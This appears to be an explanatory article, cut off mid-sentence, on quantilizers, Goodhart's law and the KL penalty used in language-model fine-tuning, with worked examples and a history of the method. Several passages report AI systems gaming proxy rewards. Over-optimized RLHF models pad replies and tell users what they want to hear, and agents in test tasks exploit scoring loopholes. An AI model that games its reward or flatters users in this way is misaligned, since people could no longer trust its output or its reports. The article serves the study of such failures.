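# Quantilizers and the KL Penalty in Language Model Fine-Tuning

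## Proxy rewards, trusted distributions and KL divergence

A quantilizer is a design for an AI system that picks at random from the best few percent of a trusted range of actions, instead of picking the single best one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015. The KL penalty, a term in the training objective of many language models, lowers a model's training score as the model drifts from an earlier version of itself. Both are meant to get useful work out of optimising a score that is only roughly right. Some writers on AI safety regard the penalty as a form of quantilization. Judging that claim requires understanding how scores fail and how to measure how far a system has moved from its starting point.

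### Goodhart's law

Designers can rarely write down everything they want as a formula, so they give the system a proxy reward, a score that they can compute but that usually omits something. Taylor's example, in the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*, is an agent tasked with making money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The crash is a hidden cost, meaning harm that an action does and the proxy reward leaves out.

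An omission of this kind may do little damage while the system optimises weakly and a great deal once it optimises hard. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general observation in 1975 when writing about monetary policy, and the popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with school exams. A mark is the sum of what the student knows and everything else that affects the mark, such as lucky guesses or copying. In an ordinary class the second part is small, so the top mark probably belongs to someone who knows the subject, though it tends to overstate that student's knowledge because picking the highest total also favours good luck. If the search widens from thirty students to every possible way of producing an exam paper, a perfect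 paper can come from someone who copied the answer sheet and knows nothing. The marking scheme hasn't changed, but the search now includes the cases where the error is largest, and it selects them because a large error in the right direction is one way to get a high total.

The top mark that overstates ability and the copied paper are different failures. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, calls the first regressional Goodhart. The choice turns out worse than its score suggested, but it may still be a good one. The second is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leaves the range where score and goal went together at all. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make a related distinction between over-optimisation that is useless for the true goal and over-optimisation that harms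 it. They prove that which one occurs depends on how often the gap between score and goal takes extreme values.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They built small simulated environments (grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems), sampled a true reward and a series of proxies for each, and optimised the proxies increasingly hard. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the toy environments and random rewards they used, so it can't be carried over to language models, but it does show that a drop is neither very rare nor inevitable.

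### Starting from ordinary behaviour

If the trouble comes from actions that only an extensive search would find, one remedy is to avoid such actions. Suppose the designers have a base distribution γ over actions that they trust on the whole, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to perform them. They don't need to know which actions in it are bad, as long as bad ones are rare. *Embedded Agency* compares this distribution to a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A person who takes an apple at random will almost certainly get a good one, while a person who searches the heap as hard as possible for the apple that scores highest on a faulty test may end up with the rotten one.

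Random draws from γ only reproduce ordinary behaviour, though, and nobody needs an AI system for that. The system has to move some way from γ towards higher scores. A quantilizer does so by discarding all but the top-scoring fraction of γ and drawing at random from what remains. A KL penalty leaves the system free to choose any distribution and subtracts an amount from its score that grows with the distance from γ. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, compress the common idea into the words of their title. They also name its price, which is that a system held near familiar behaviour gives up the best policies along with the catastrophic ones. (A policy, in this literature, is a rule that gives each possible action or output a probability.)

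### The probability ratio and KL divergence

Two quantities measure how far a new policy π has moved from γ. The probability ratio concerns a single output x:

π(x) / γ(x)

A ratio of 3 means that the new policy produces x three times as often as the base distribution does. A ratio of 1 means no change. The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, condenses all the ratios into one number. It is the average of their logarithms, with the average taken over outputs of the new policy:

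KL(π ‖ γ) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / γ(x) )

The sum runs over all outputs x. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

In this example, a system can give only three replies to a question: a dull but sound one, a good one, and a garbled one that happens to score well on the proxy. The table compares the base distribution with two policies that have moved away from it.

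| Reply | γ | Policy A | Ratio for A | Policy B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Good | 0.16 | 0.48 | 3 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Garbled | 0.04 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.20 | 5 |

For policy A the divergence is 0.40 · log 0.5 + 0.48 · log 3 + 0.12 · log 3 = −0.277 + 0.527 + 0.132, or about 0.38 nats. For policy B it is 0.64 · log 0.8 + 0.16 · log 1 + 0.20 · log 5, or about 0.18 nats. B's divergence from γ is less than half of A's, yet B makes the garbled reply five times as likely as γ does, while A makes it only three times as likely. This can happen because the divergence is an average of log ratios, which can be small even when one of the ratios is large.

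Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence in terms of an observer who sees outputs of the new policy π but doesn't know whether they came from π or γ. The divergence is the amount of evidence for π that the observer can expect to gain. At 0.18 nats, a single reply provides very little evidence of its origin.

KL divergence is not symmetric, although it is often called "KL distance". It is about 0.38 nats with policy A first and γ second, but about 0.33 with the order reversed. The order matters for safety. With the new policy first, the divergence is large if the policy often does things that γ hardly ever does, and infinite if it ever does something that has zero probability under γ. The divergence grows much less when the policy stops doing things that γ often does, and even a policy that never gave the dull reply would have a finite divergence.

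### The probability of a whole text

A language model's replies are far too numerous to list in a table, but the same arithmetic applies to them. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

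π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A language model is a probability distribution over complete texts, because multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token in turn gives the probability of the whole text. For example, a three-token reply whose tokens get probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.02. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats language models this way. A language model could therefore serve as γ, with each complete text as one action.

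Probability ratios multiply across the tokens of a text, so small changes accumulate. If fine-tuning makes each token of a 200-token reply 1.02 times as likely, the whole reply becomes about 52 times as likely.

Computing the exact KL divergence would require summing over all possible texts, which is infeasible, so developers estimate it. Lambert describes the usual method in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models. The model in training writes a reply, and the developers' code looks up the log-probability of each token in that reply under the new model and under the old one. The code adds up the log-probabilities for each model and subtracts the old model's total from the new model's. The result is the logarithm of the probability ratio for that reply, and its average over many replies approaches the KL divergence.

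### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers have mostly applied the KL penalty to language models during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to earn a higher reward, and in RLHF the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text from the internet, and this procedure turned it into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The procedure has three steps.

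1. Contractors write good replies to a set of prompts, about 13,000 in this case, and the developers train the model to imitate them. The resulting model can already answer questions. It becomes the reference model.
2. Contractors compare replies. For each of some 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. The developers then train a separate reward model that gives any reply a single number. The gap between two replies' numbers stands for the odds that a person would prefer one to the other, so a reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.
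3. The language model writes replies to further prompts, about 31,000 of them, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher, less a penalty for departing from the reference model.

Like the exam mark, the reward model is a proxy. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so part of the shortfall reflects disagreement among people about what a good reply is. Training can exploit the remaining errors. According to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, when training optimizes the reward too hard, replies tend to grow longer because length scores well, and models tend to tell users what they want to hear. Overoptimization is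 the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls.

Ouyang and colleagues added one further term in their main models to preserve skill at ordinary text prediction. Without it, the objective of the reinforcement learning step is to find the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ γ)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and π's replies to them. The reference model takes the place of γ, and the divergence is also averaged over prompts. β sets the strength of the penalty. The larger β is, the more reward a policy must gain to offset each nat of divergence.

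The three-reply example shows the effect when the proxy reward is 0 for the dull reply, 1 for the good one and, mistakenly, 2 for the garbled one.

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence from γ | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, unchanged | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Policy A | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Policy B | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
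| Always garbled | 2.00 | 3.22 | −1.22 | 1.68 |

With no penalty, the best policy is to produce garbled text every time. At β = 1 that policy scores below the unmodified reference model, but at β = 0.1 it scores higher again, so the protection depends on β. At β = 1 policy B also scores higher than policy A, even though B's whole gain comes from garbled replies and A gives more good ones. The penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference model, but it contains no information about which high-scoring replies are mistakes. In a common variant, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes, developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target.

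### Two designs that look alike

The quantilizer and the KL-penalised language model both start with a distribution of fairly safe behaviour and a score that nobody fully trusts, and both raise the score without fully maximising it. They differ in the support behind them. Taylor proved that a quantilizer drawing from the top 10% of γ has, on average, at most ten times the hidden cost of drawing from γ itself. The KL penalty is supported by its use in practice. Lambert describes it as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026, though some recent training recipes for reasoning models and agents drop it. Ouyang and colleagues said they included it to prevent overoptimization, but Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that its motivation was "not widely understood".

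Researchers have not settled how closely quantilization and KL regularisation (training with a KL penalty) are related. Cohen and colleagues call them "closely related", whereas *Correlated Proxies* (2024) lists quantilizers among the alternatives to KL regularisation. Quantilizers come with a proved limit on harm, but it is the KL penalty that has been used to train widely used language models. What do the two methods share, and does any part of the proof carry over to the penalty?

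## What a quantilizer is and what was proved about it

The top fraction from which a q-quantilizer draws, q, is a share of γ's probability, whatever the number of actions. To find the cut-off for a 0.2-quantilizer, start at the action with the highest proxy reward and work down the ranking, adding up each action's probability under γ, until the total reaches 0.2. The agent draws only from that group, and within the group it keeps γ's proportions. As a rule for the new policy π:

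π(a) = γ(a) / q for actions above the cut-off

π(a) = 0 for actions below it

The action at which the running total crosses q gets the remaining probability. Ties can go in any order. At q = 1, the agent imitates γ. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that γ sometimes produces.

For example, an agent that trades shares for a client might have ten strategies to choose from, with profit in thousands of dollars as its proxy reward. Strategy A makes by far the most money but sets off a small market crash, and the damage to everyone else is a hidden cost of 100. Strategy F has a hidden cost of 5, and the other eight have none.

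| Strategy | Proxy reward | Hidden cost | γ | 0.2-quantilizer | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 5 |
| C | 16 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 |
| D | 12 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 8 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| J | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

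A, B and C together have probability 0.10 under γ, so the cut-off falls partway through D. Expected profit rises from 8.92 under γ to 16.5 under the quantilizer, and expected hidden cost rises from 2 to 5. Subtracting the hidden cost gives an average true value of 11.5 for the quantilizer and 6.92 for ordinary trading. A maximiser would choose A every time, which has a profit of 50 but a true value of −50.

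### The limit on hidden cost

Taylor posted the two central proofs in September 2015 and published them in a workshop paper the following year. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends both results.

The cost limit follows from the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, as the last column of the table shows. The probability ratio is exactly 1/q for actions above the cut-off and zero for those below it, so only the action at the cut-off needs checking. That action and those ranked above it have a total probability of at least q under γ, so multiplying their probabilities by 1/q would give a total of at least 1. The actions above the cut-off each get their full multiplied probability, so the probability left for the action at the cut-off is at most γ(a)/q.

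Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

E_π[c] = Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[c]

The expected hidden cost of the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of γ. In the trading example, the limit is 5 × 2 = 10, and the actual expected cost is 5. The derivation doesn't use the values of c, so the limit holds for every non-negative cost function, including costs that nobody has thought of.

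The converse also holds. Suppose a policy π makes some action a* more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. Consider a cost function that equals 1/γ(a*) for that action and zero for all others. Its expected value is exactly 1 under γ and π(a*)/γ(a*) under π. The second value is more than 1/q, so π breaks the cost limit for this function. A policy therefore keeps to the limit for every possible cost function only if its largest probability ratio is at most 1/q, and the worst case depends only on that ratio.

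Taylor had used that largest ratio earlier in 2015, in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, under the name "bits of unnaturalness". In the post's example, a machine learns a distribution over burritos from samples and then assembles new ones atom by atom. If it can print only some of the burritos in that distribution, and restricts itself to those, each printable burrito becomes likelier by a factor of one over their combined probability. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of that factor. Ordinary burrito-making has a fair chance of producing the same result if the number is low, but would almost never produce it if the number is very high, as in the post's bad case, where every printable burrito contains a dangerous nanomachine. One reader commented that taking the maximum makes this measure different from KL divergence, and perhaps harder to game.

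The limit also answers an old objection to satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. A satisficing agent might find that the easiest such plan is to build a maximiser to do the work. MIRI noted that a quantilizer avoids this if γ assigns such delegation a very low probability. If a person would build a maximiser one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that person's behaviour does so at most one time in ten thousand.

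### The highest proxy reward under that limit

An agent can easily meet a low limit on cost by doing nothing new. Taylor's second result is that the quantilizer also gets as much proxy reward as the limit allows.

Since the cost limit is equivalent to a cap on each ratio, the designer's problem is to maximise expected proxy reward while giving no action a probability above γ(a)/q. In the trading example with q = 0.2, the caps for A, B, C and D are 0.05, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.75. The designer should give the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The first three actions take 0.50 in total and D takes the other 0.50, which gives the quantilizer's column in the table. Any other allocation within the caps leaves some action below its cap while giving probability to a lower-ranked one, and moving that probability to the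 higher-ranked action can only raise the expected proxy reward. In this example, therefore, no policy that keeps every ratio at or below 5 has an expected profit above 16.5.

The quantilizer is optimal only in the sense that it has the highest proxy reward among policies with the same worst-case limit on cost. Designers who knew where the hidden costs were could find a policy with a higher true value, but they could also have included those costs in the proxy.

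The result also counts against some methods that look similar. An engineer might score each action by its proxy reward plus a bonus for being likely under γ, and have the system take the action with the highest total. This system puts all its probability on one action, so the ratio for that action is 1/γ(a), which is 100 for strategy A. As Carey points out, any single action in a continuous space has probability zero under γ, so the possible loss has no limit. The argument applies to systems that settle on one action and doesn't cover those that balance the two aims while still choosing at random.

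### Quantilization as a defence against Goodhart's law

In January 2016 Taylor restated the result as an answer to Goodhart's law. Suppose that the proxy differs from an action's true value by at most k on average over ordinary actions drawn from γ, and that nothing is known about where the errors lie. An imagined adversary sees the agent's policy and then distributes the errors to do the most damage. The problem is to find the policy that does best against this adversary.

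The adversary gains nothing by making an action better than its score, since that would use up some of the permitted error to help the agent. All the error is therefore hidden cost, with an average of at most k under γ. The adversary does the most damage by putting this cost on the action whose probability the policy has increased by the largest factor relative to γ. If that factor is 1/q, the largest expected loss the adversary can cause is k/q. The designer wants the highest expected proxy reward for each value of that loss, and by the previous result, a q-quantilizer achieves it. The best policy against the adversary is therefore a quantilizer for some value of q.

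That value depends on k and on how quickly the proxy reward rises towards the top of the ranking. In the trading example, the average hidden cost under γ is 2, so k = 2.

| q | Expected proxy reward | Actual hidden cost | Worst-case hidden cost | Actual value | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.92 | 2 | 2 | 6.92 | 6.92 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 2.5 | 4 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.2 | 16.5 | 5 | 10 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
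| 0.1 | 21 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 20 | 40 | 6 | −14 |

A designer who knows only that k = 2 should choose q = 0.5, which has the highest guaranteed value in this list. A designer who could see the hidden costs would choose 0.2 and do better, because the guarantee assumes an adversary placed the costs and the actual costs were not placed that way. Taylor's version also lets the agent decline to act, which counts as zero. If k were 10, every value of q would have a negative guarantee, so the agent should do nothing.

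If all actions have the same proxy reward, the agent gains nothing by departing from γ, so imitation is best. If k is zero, the agent can safely maximise among the actions that γ produces. Between these extremes, k/q grows rapidly as q shrinks while the proxy reward usually grows slowly, so moderate values of q tend to give the best guarantee.

### When the proxy misses benefits as well as harms

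The theorem assumes that hidden costs are never negative, that γ itself has a low expected cost, and that someone can sample from γ or otherwise compute with it. Carey showed that the guarantee depends on the first assumption, even though a negative hidden cost is just a benefit that the proxy failed to count.

Carey splits the true performance of an action into its proxy reward and a hidden reward, which is negative where there is a hidden cost. The designers know only that the hidden reward averages at least −k under γ. The policy with the best guarantee depends on how high and how low the hidden reward can be. In the table below, r is the proxy reward and m is a fixed limit.

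| What the proxy can miss | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, benefits up to m | Quantilizer | E_π[r] − k/q − m(1 − q)/q |
| Harms up to m, benefits of any size | Maximiser or imitator, whichever figure is higher | max r − m for the maximiser, E_γ[r] − k for the imitator |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Imitator | E_γ[r] − k |

Taylor's setting is the top row with m = 0. Allowing for missed benefits can weaken the guarantee considerably. If the proxy in the trading example could miss benefits of up to 3, the guarantee for q = 0.5 would fall from 8.6 to 5.6, below the 6.92 that plain imitation guarantees. A quantilizer with q = 0.8, which stays closer to imitation, would still guarantee 7.25.

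In the middle row, harm can't exceed m, so the maximiser may as well take the highest score available. This works well when m is small. If harm can reach 20, the trading maximiser guarantees 50 − 20 = 30. If harm can reach 100, it guarantees only −50, and imitation is the better choice.

The bottom row is the least favourable case for the quantilizer. Any policy other than γ makes some actions more likely than they are under γ and others less likely. The adversary can attach an enormous harm to one of the more likely actions and an enormous benefit to one of the less likely ones, sized so that they cancel under γ and its average loss still looks acceptable. The new policy takes the harmful action more often and the beneficial one less often, so the adversary can make its expected loss arbitrarily large unless the policy imitates γ exactly.

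Taylor's proof requires hidden costs to have a lower limit, because the derivation multiplies costs that are at least zero, but it doesn't require an upper limit. An action can have a hidden cost of a billion if it is rare enough under γ to keep the average low. A reader of a later post on quantilizers mistakenly wrote that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit. The reader's concern still matters in practice, because anyone who wants to use the theorem has to know roughly the average cost under γ, and a sample of ordinary actions reveals little about disasters too rare to appear in it.

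### Carey's experiments

Carey also built three test environments by altering standard reinforcement learning tasks so that the proxy reward and the true reward came apart.

- In Mountain Car-RR, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finishing line as quickly as possible. The proxy reward is how far to the right the car is at each moment. The demonstrations were 901 runs that Carey played by hand.
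- In Hopper-RR, a simulated walking robot should stay up and travel forwards. The proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 runs in about four hours.
- In Video Pinball-RR, the proxy is the score in an Atari game. The true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that earns points indefinitely. The data were 380 human games from an existing collection.

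For each task, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept a top fraction ranging from a half to a hundredth, and trained a neural network to imitate those kept. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

The maximising agents exploited the proxy in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. All three earned high proxy rewards but low true ones, and the quantilizers did better in every environment. The quantilizers compared less well with plain imitation. In Hopper-RR, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, and those with larger q did about as well as it. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Carey's abstract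 says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true when the baseline is a maximiser but not when it is the imitator.

The results don't match the theory either. Only the pinball task satisfies the condition for a guarantee, because its hidden reward is a pure penalty, but the one clear success came in Hopper-RR, which has no guarantee. Carey suggests that practice might depart from the theorem because the system saw only samples from γ and because the trained network only approximates the quantilizer. The amount of data probably matters too, since a tenth of the pinball collection is 38 games, which is very little for learning pinball from images of the screen. The experiments are decent evidence that staying near demonstrations prevents the crudest exploitation of a proxy, but weak evidence that selecting the top demonstrations improves on imitating all of them.

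Carey notes that in 2017 Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch arrived at quantilization independently of Taylor, in research on planning with learned models of the world. Their proxy reward was the performance that the learned model predicted for a plan. They did not analyse in detail why the approach worked.

### Ordinary actions with large effects that cancel

Taylor worried, in the burrito post and again alongside the September 2015 proof, that the assumption that γ has a low expected cost may fail even for ordinary behaviour. Small actions have long chains of consequences. Making one burrito delays someone by a minute, which changes whom they meet, and over decades the consequences could be very good or very bad. People ignore such effects because they can't predict them and because the good and bad ones roughly cancel.

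Harms and benefits don't cancel in the theorem, because only harm counts as a cost. Suppose that half of all everyday actions eventually do 1,000 units of good and half do 1,000 units of harm. The average effect of behaving normally is zero, but the average hidden cost is 500. A 0.5-quantilizer may then have an expected cost of up to 1,000, which happens if its ranking discards exactly the beneficial half. Taylor observed that a single bit of unnaturalness, a doubling of probabilities, is enough for this. The theorem still holds in this case but gives no useful guarantee. The example corresponds to the bottom row of Carey's table, where harms and benefits are both too large to ignore.

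If the ranking is unrelated to the distant consequences, selection keeps equal shares of the good and bad halves, so they still cancel. The problem arises when the proxy happens to track those consequences, and a very capable agent might be able to predict them where people can't. Taylor left open how serious this is in practice and suggested looking for ways to limit how far a computation can exploit such effects. MIRI listed the problem among the design's known weaknesses, along with poor behaviour over repeated decisions.

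### A maximiser with a few bits of choice

A more sweeping objection appeared in 2021 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on quantilizers. According to this objection, a q-quantilizer is in practice a perfect maximiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. The limit is between six and seven bits for q = 0.01 and about twenty bits for q = one in a million. Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with the idea, so on this view quantilizers fail too.

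Suppose that strategies are strings of bits and that a strategy which takes n bits to describe has a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ under γ. The best n-bit strategy then has about that probability, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 1 in 2ⁿ discards everything worse than it and performs at least as well as a maximiser restricted to n-bit strategies. For the converse, let a pseudo-random generator produce a long list of strategies drawn from γ. About one in every 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 1 in 2ⁿ. The position of such a strategy on the list is a number of about n bits, so a maximiser allowed n bits plus a small fixed number of extra bits can select it, and performs at least as well as a typical draw from the quantilizer.

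Other contributors replied that the result depends on the base distribution. For example, a humanoid robot might be asked to make coffee. If γ consists of random motor commands, almost every action leaves the robot twitching on the floor. For the robot to do anything useful, q would have to be so small, and 1/q so large, that the cost limit would be meaningless. If γ instead comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer will make coffee more reliably than they do. In the objection's terms, this quantilizer is an imitator of people to which a maximiser adds two bits of choice. Those bits select among things a person might have done, so they can't specify a plan that no person would have had.

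The person who raised the objection confirmed that it assumes a γ in which an n-bit strategy has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. Given that assumption, the equivalence is a useful way to read q as a measure of how much influence the maximiser has, though not of whether that much influence is dangerous. A γ built from random programs already contains, in tiny proportions, everything that a short program can do, so twenty bits of selection from it carries a different risk from twenty bits of selection from human attempts to make coffee.

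### Where the base distribution comes from

The quantilizer's usefulness and its safety both come from γ, and Taylor's theorem is silent on how to obtain one. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, took up the obvious candidate, a language model trained on text that people have written. The user prompts the model with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task, samples several answers and keeps one of the best. (Keeping the single best of n samples is only roughly the same thing as quantilizing.)

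Jermyn doubted that this gains much. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a person. Asking for an exceptional biologist improves the answers, but such a biologist may also invent something with terrible side effects. Stricter selection reaches less likely text, which might come from that biologist on the best day of their career, or from a simulated AI pretending to be a good biologist. The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't rule this out, since selection can make anything in γ up to 1/q times as likely. Selecting the top fraction q also requires roughly 1/q samples, so ten bits of selection take about a thousand samples, and Jermyn thought that the same computing power would probably achieve more in a larger model.

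Quantilization doesn't always require sampling. For small environments with a finite number of states, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an algorithm that computes the policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. For large problems, a response to Taylor's September 2015 proof proposed training the agent against a second system that searches for the cost function on which the agent does worst relative to γ. Both could learn by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The protection would then cover only the cost functions that the second system can learn, whereas the theorem covers all of them. LessWrong's reference entry, *Quantilization*, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

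A reader replied to Jermyn that quantilizers were meant to be safer than a system that searches for high scores without any model of ordinary behaviour, not to make a language model safer. They were meant for cases where the training text really is safe and mild selection is enough. The reader saw an unsafe γ as the greater danger. To save compute, the reader suggested doing the selection once and training a second model on the selected answers.

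## How the KL penalty entered language model training

The KL penalty is older than the quantilizer. It comes from KL control, a branch of the mathematics of controlling partly random systems. Emanuel Todorov published a paper on KL control in 2007, eight years before Taylor's first proofs, and Hilbert Kappen and two colleagues published another in 2012. An agent in KL control starts with a prior policy, a rule of behaviour it has before taking up the task. It then tries to earn as much reward as it can while departing from that policy as little as possible, as measured by the KL divergence.

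*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) describes two early methods that penalize divergence from a prior policy. In one, the prior is the agent's own policy from the previous round of training, so the penalty only keeps each update small. In the other, the prior gives every action the same probability, and the penalty counteracts a tendency to overestimate future rewards. Neither prior was chosen because its actions are mostly sensible, so neither is a base distribution in Taylor's sense. Jaques and colleagues did choose their prior for that reason, using a neural network trained on existing songs.

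### Melodies and molecules

They trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to stretches that repeated one note too often. The team then turned the advice in a textbook on composition into a reward function. Melodies earned reward for staying in key, starting on the tonic, resolving large leaps and repeating motifs, and lost it for repeating a note too often. Jaques and colleagues called these rules an incomplete measure of success, and wrote that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". Earlier researchers had also applied reinforcement learning to pre-trained networks, but they assumed that the reward described the whole task, and they let training overwrite what the network had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original network, which serves as γ, and trained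 another copy to maximise

E[ r ] / c − KL(π ‖ γ)

Multiplying by c gives E[ r ] − c · KL(π ‖ γ), which is the RLHF objective with c in place of β.

They also tried a simpler version, in which each note earned its musical reward plus the logarithm of its probability under γ. The best policy for that objective always plays the note with the highest total, which makes it one of the designs that Taylor's second result counts against. Jaques and colleagues objected to it on different grounds: a generator of melodies should vary its output. They got around the problem by sampling from the learned scores once training was over. The full KL penalty deals with it directly, because it has a second part that rewards variety:

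−KL(π ‖ γ) = E[ log γ(x) ] + entropy of π

The average is over outputs of π. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The first term favours outputs that are likely under γ, and the second discourages the policy from settling on only one of them.

Tuning nearly eliminated the excessive repetition, and the share of notes in motifs rose from 6% to about 70% or more. Listeners who compared pairs of melodies preferred those of all three tuned versions to the original network's. When the team trained on the musical rules alone, without γ, the original network gave the resulting notes an average log-probability of −3.65. This corresponds to a probability of 0.026, about the chance of picking any one of the 38 possible notes at random. The experiment shows that the penalty preserved what the network had learned from songs, but the listening test didn't include the run without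 γ, so it doesn't establish whether listeners would have noticed the difference.

The same paper's second experiment, on strings of characters that encode drug-like molecules, shows a limit of the method. The reward favoured strings that describe a valid molecule and molecules with useful chemical properties. The model exploited this by writing a single nitrogen atom over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms, and the team had to add penalties for both by hand. Even then, the tuned model preferred simple molecules with many carbon atoms. The share of valid strings rose from 30% to 36%, but a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple strings score well and that carbon is already very common under γ. A penalty for leaving γ can do little about bad outputs that γ often produces, and the quantilizer has the same weakness.

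### Chatbots trained on people's reactions

Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They had put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies, and they wanted to train better chatbots from this fixed collection. The reward was based on signs that people had enjoyed the conversation: positive sentiment, long exchanges, and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". It also included a bonus for asking questions.

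They gave two reasons for penalising divergence from a pre-trained model. First, a system that learns from a fixed dataset can't test its guesses. Its estimates are noisiest for replies that the dataset hardly covers, so when it picks the reply with the highest estimate, it tends to pick an overestimate. Second, nobody knows the true reward for a conversation, so maximising a stand-in for it may make the conversation worse.

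Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it wrote plausible English and became more cheerful and polite. Paid raters scored each chatbot from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The versions with a KL penalty totaled between 14.0 and 14.7, and those without it totaled between 10.6 and 11.9. The lowest-scoring method drew several candidate words from the pre-trained model and kept the one with the highest estimated value, which is closer in form to a quantilizer. Jaques and colleagues attributed its failure to the value estimates, which had become unrealistic as the network that produced them drifted from ordinary language.

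These results show that the penalty prevented damage. They are much weaker evidence that the training was worth doing, because the tuned chatbots drew more positive reactions than the untuned model but did not get higher quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues blamed the rewards, which they thought did not fully cover what makes a conversation good.

### GPT-2 and human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human preferences began without the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper that introduced the method for deep networks, does not mention one, according to a reader who checked it during a discussion of the LessWrong post *on learning to summarize*. Researchers had mostly tried the method in simulated environments, where an agent often starts from random behaviour and so, unlike a pre-trained language model, has no earlier policy worth preserving.

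Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the two lines of work at OpenAI. They wrote that they were "following" both papers by Jaques when they used a KL constraint to keep the fine-tuned model from drifting too far. Their starting point was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Some of the models learned to continue a passage from a novel in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, and others learned to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Each output y for a prompt x earned

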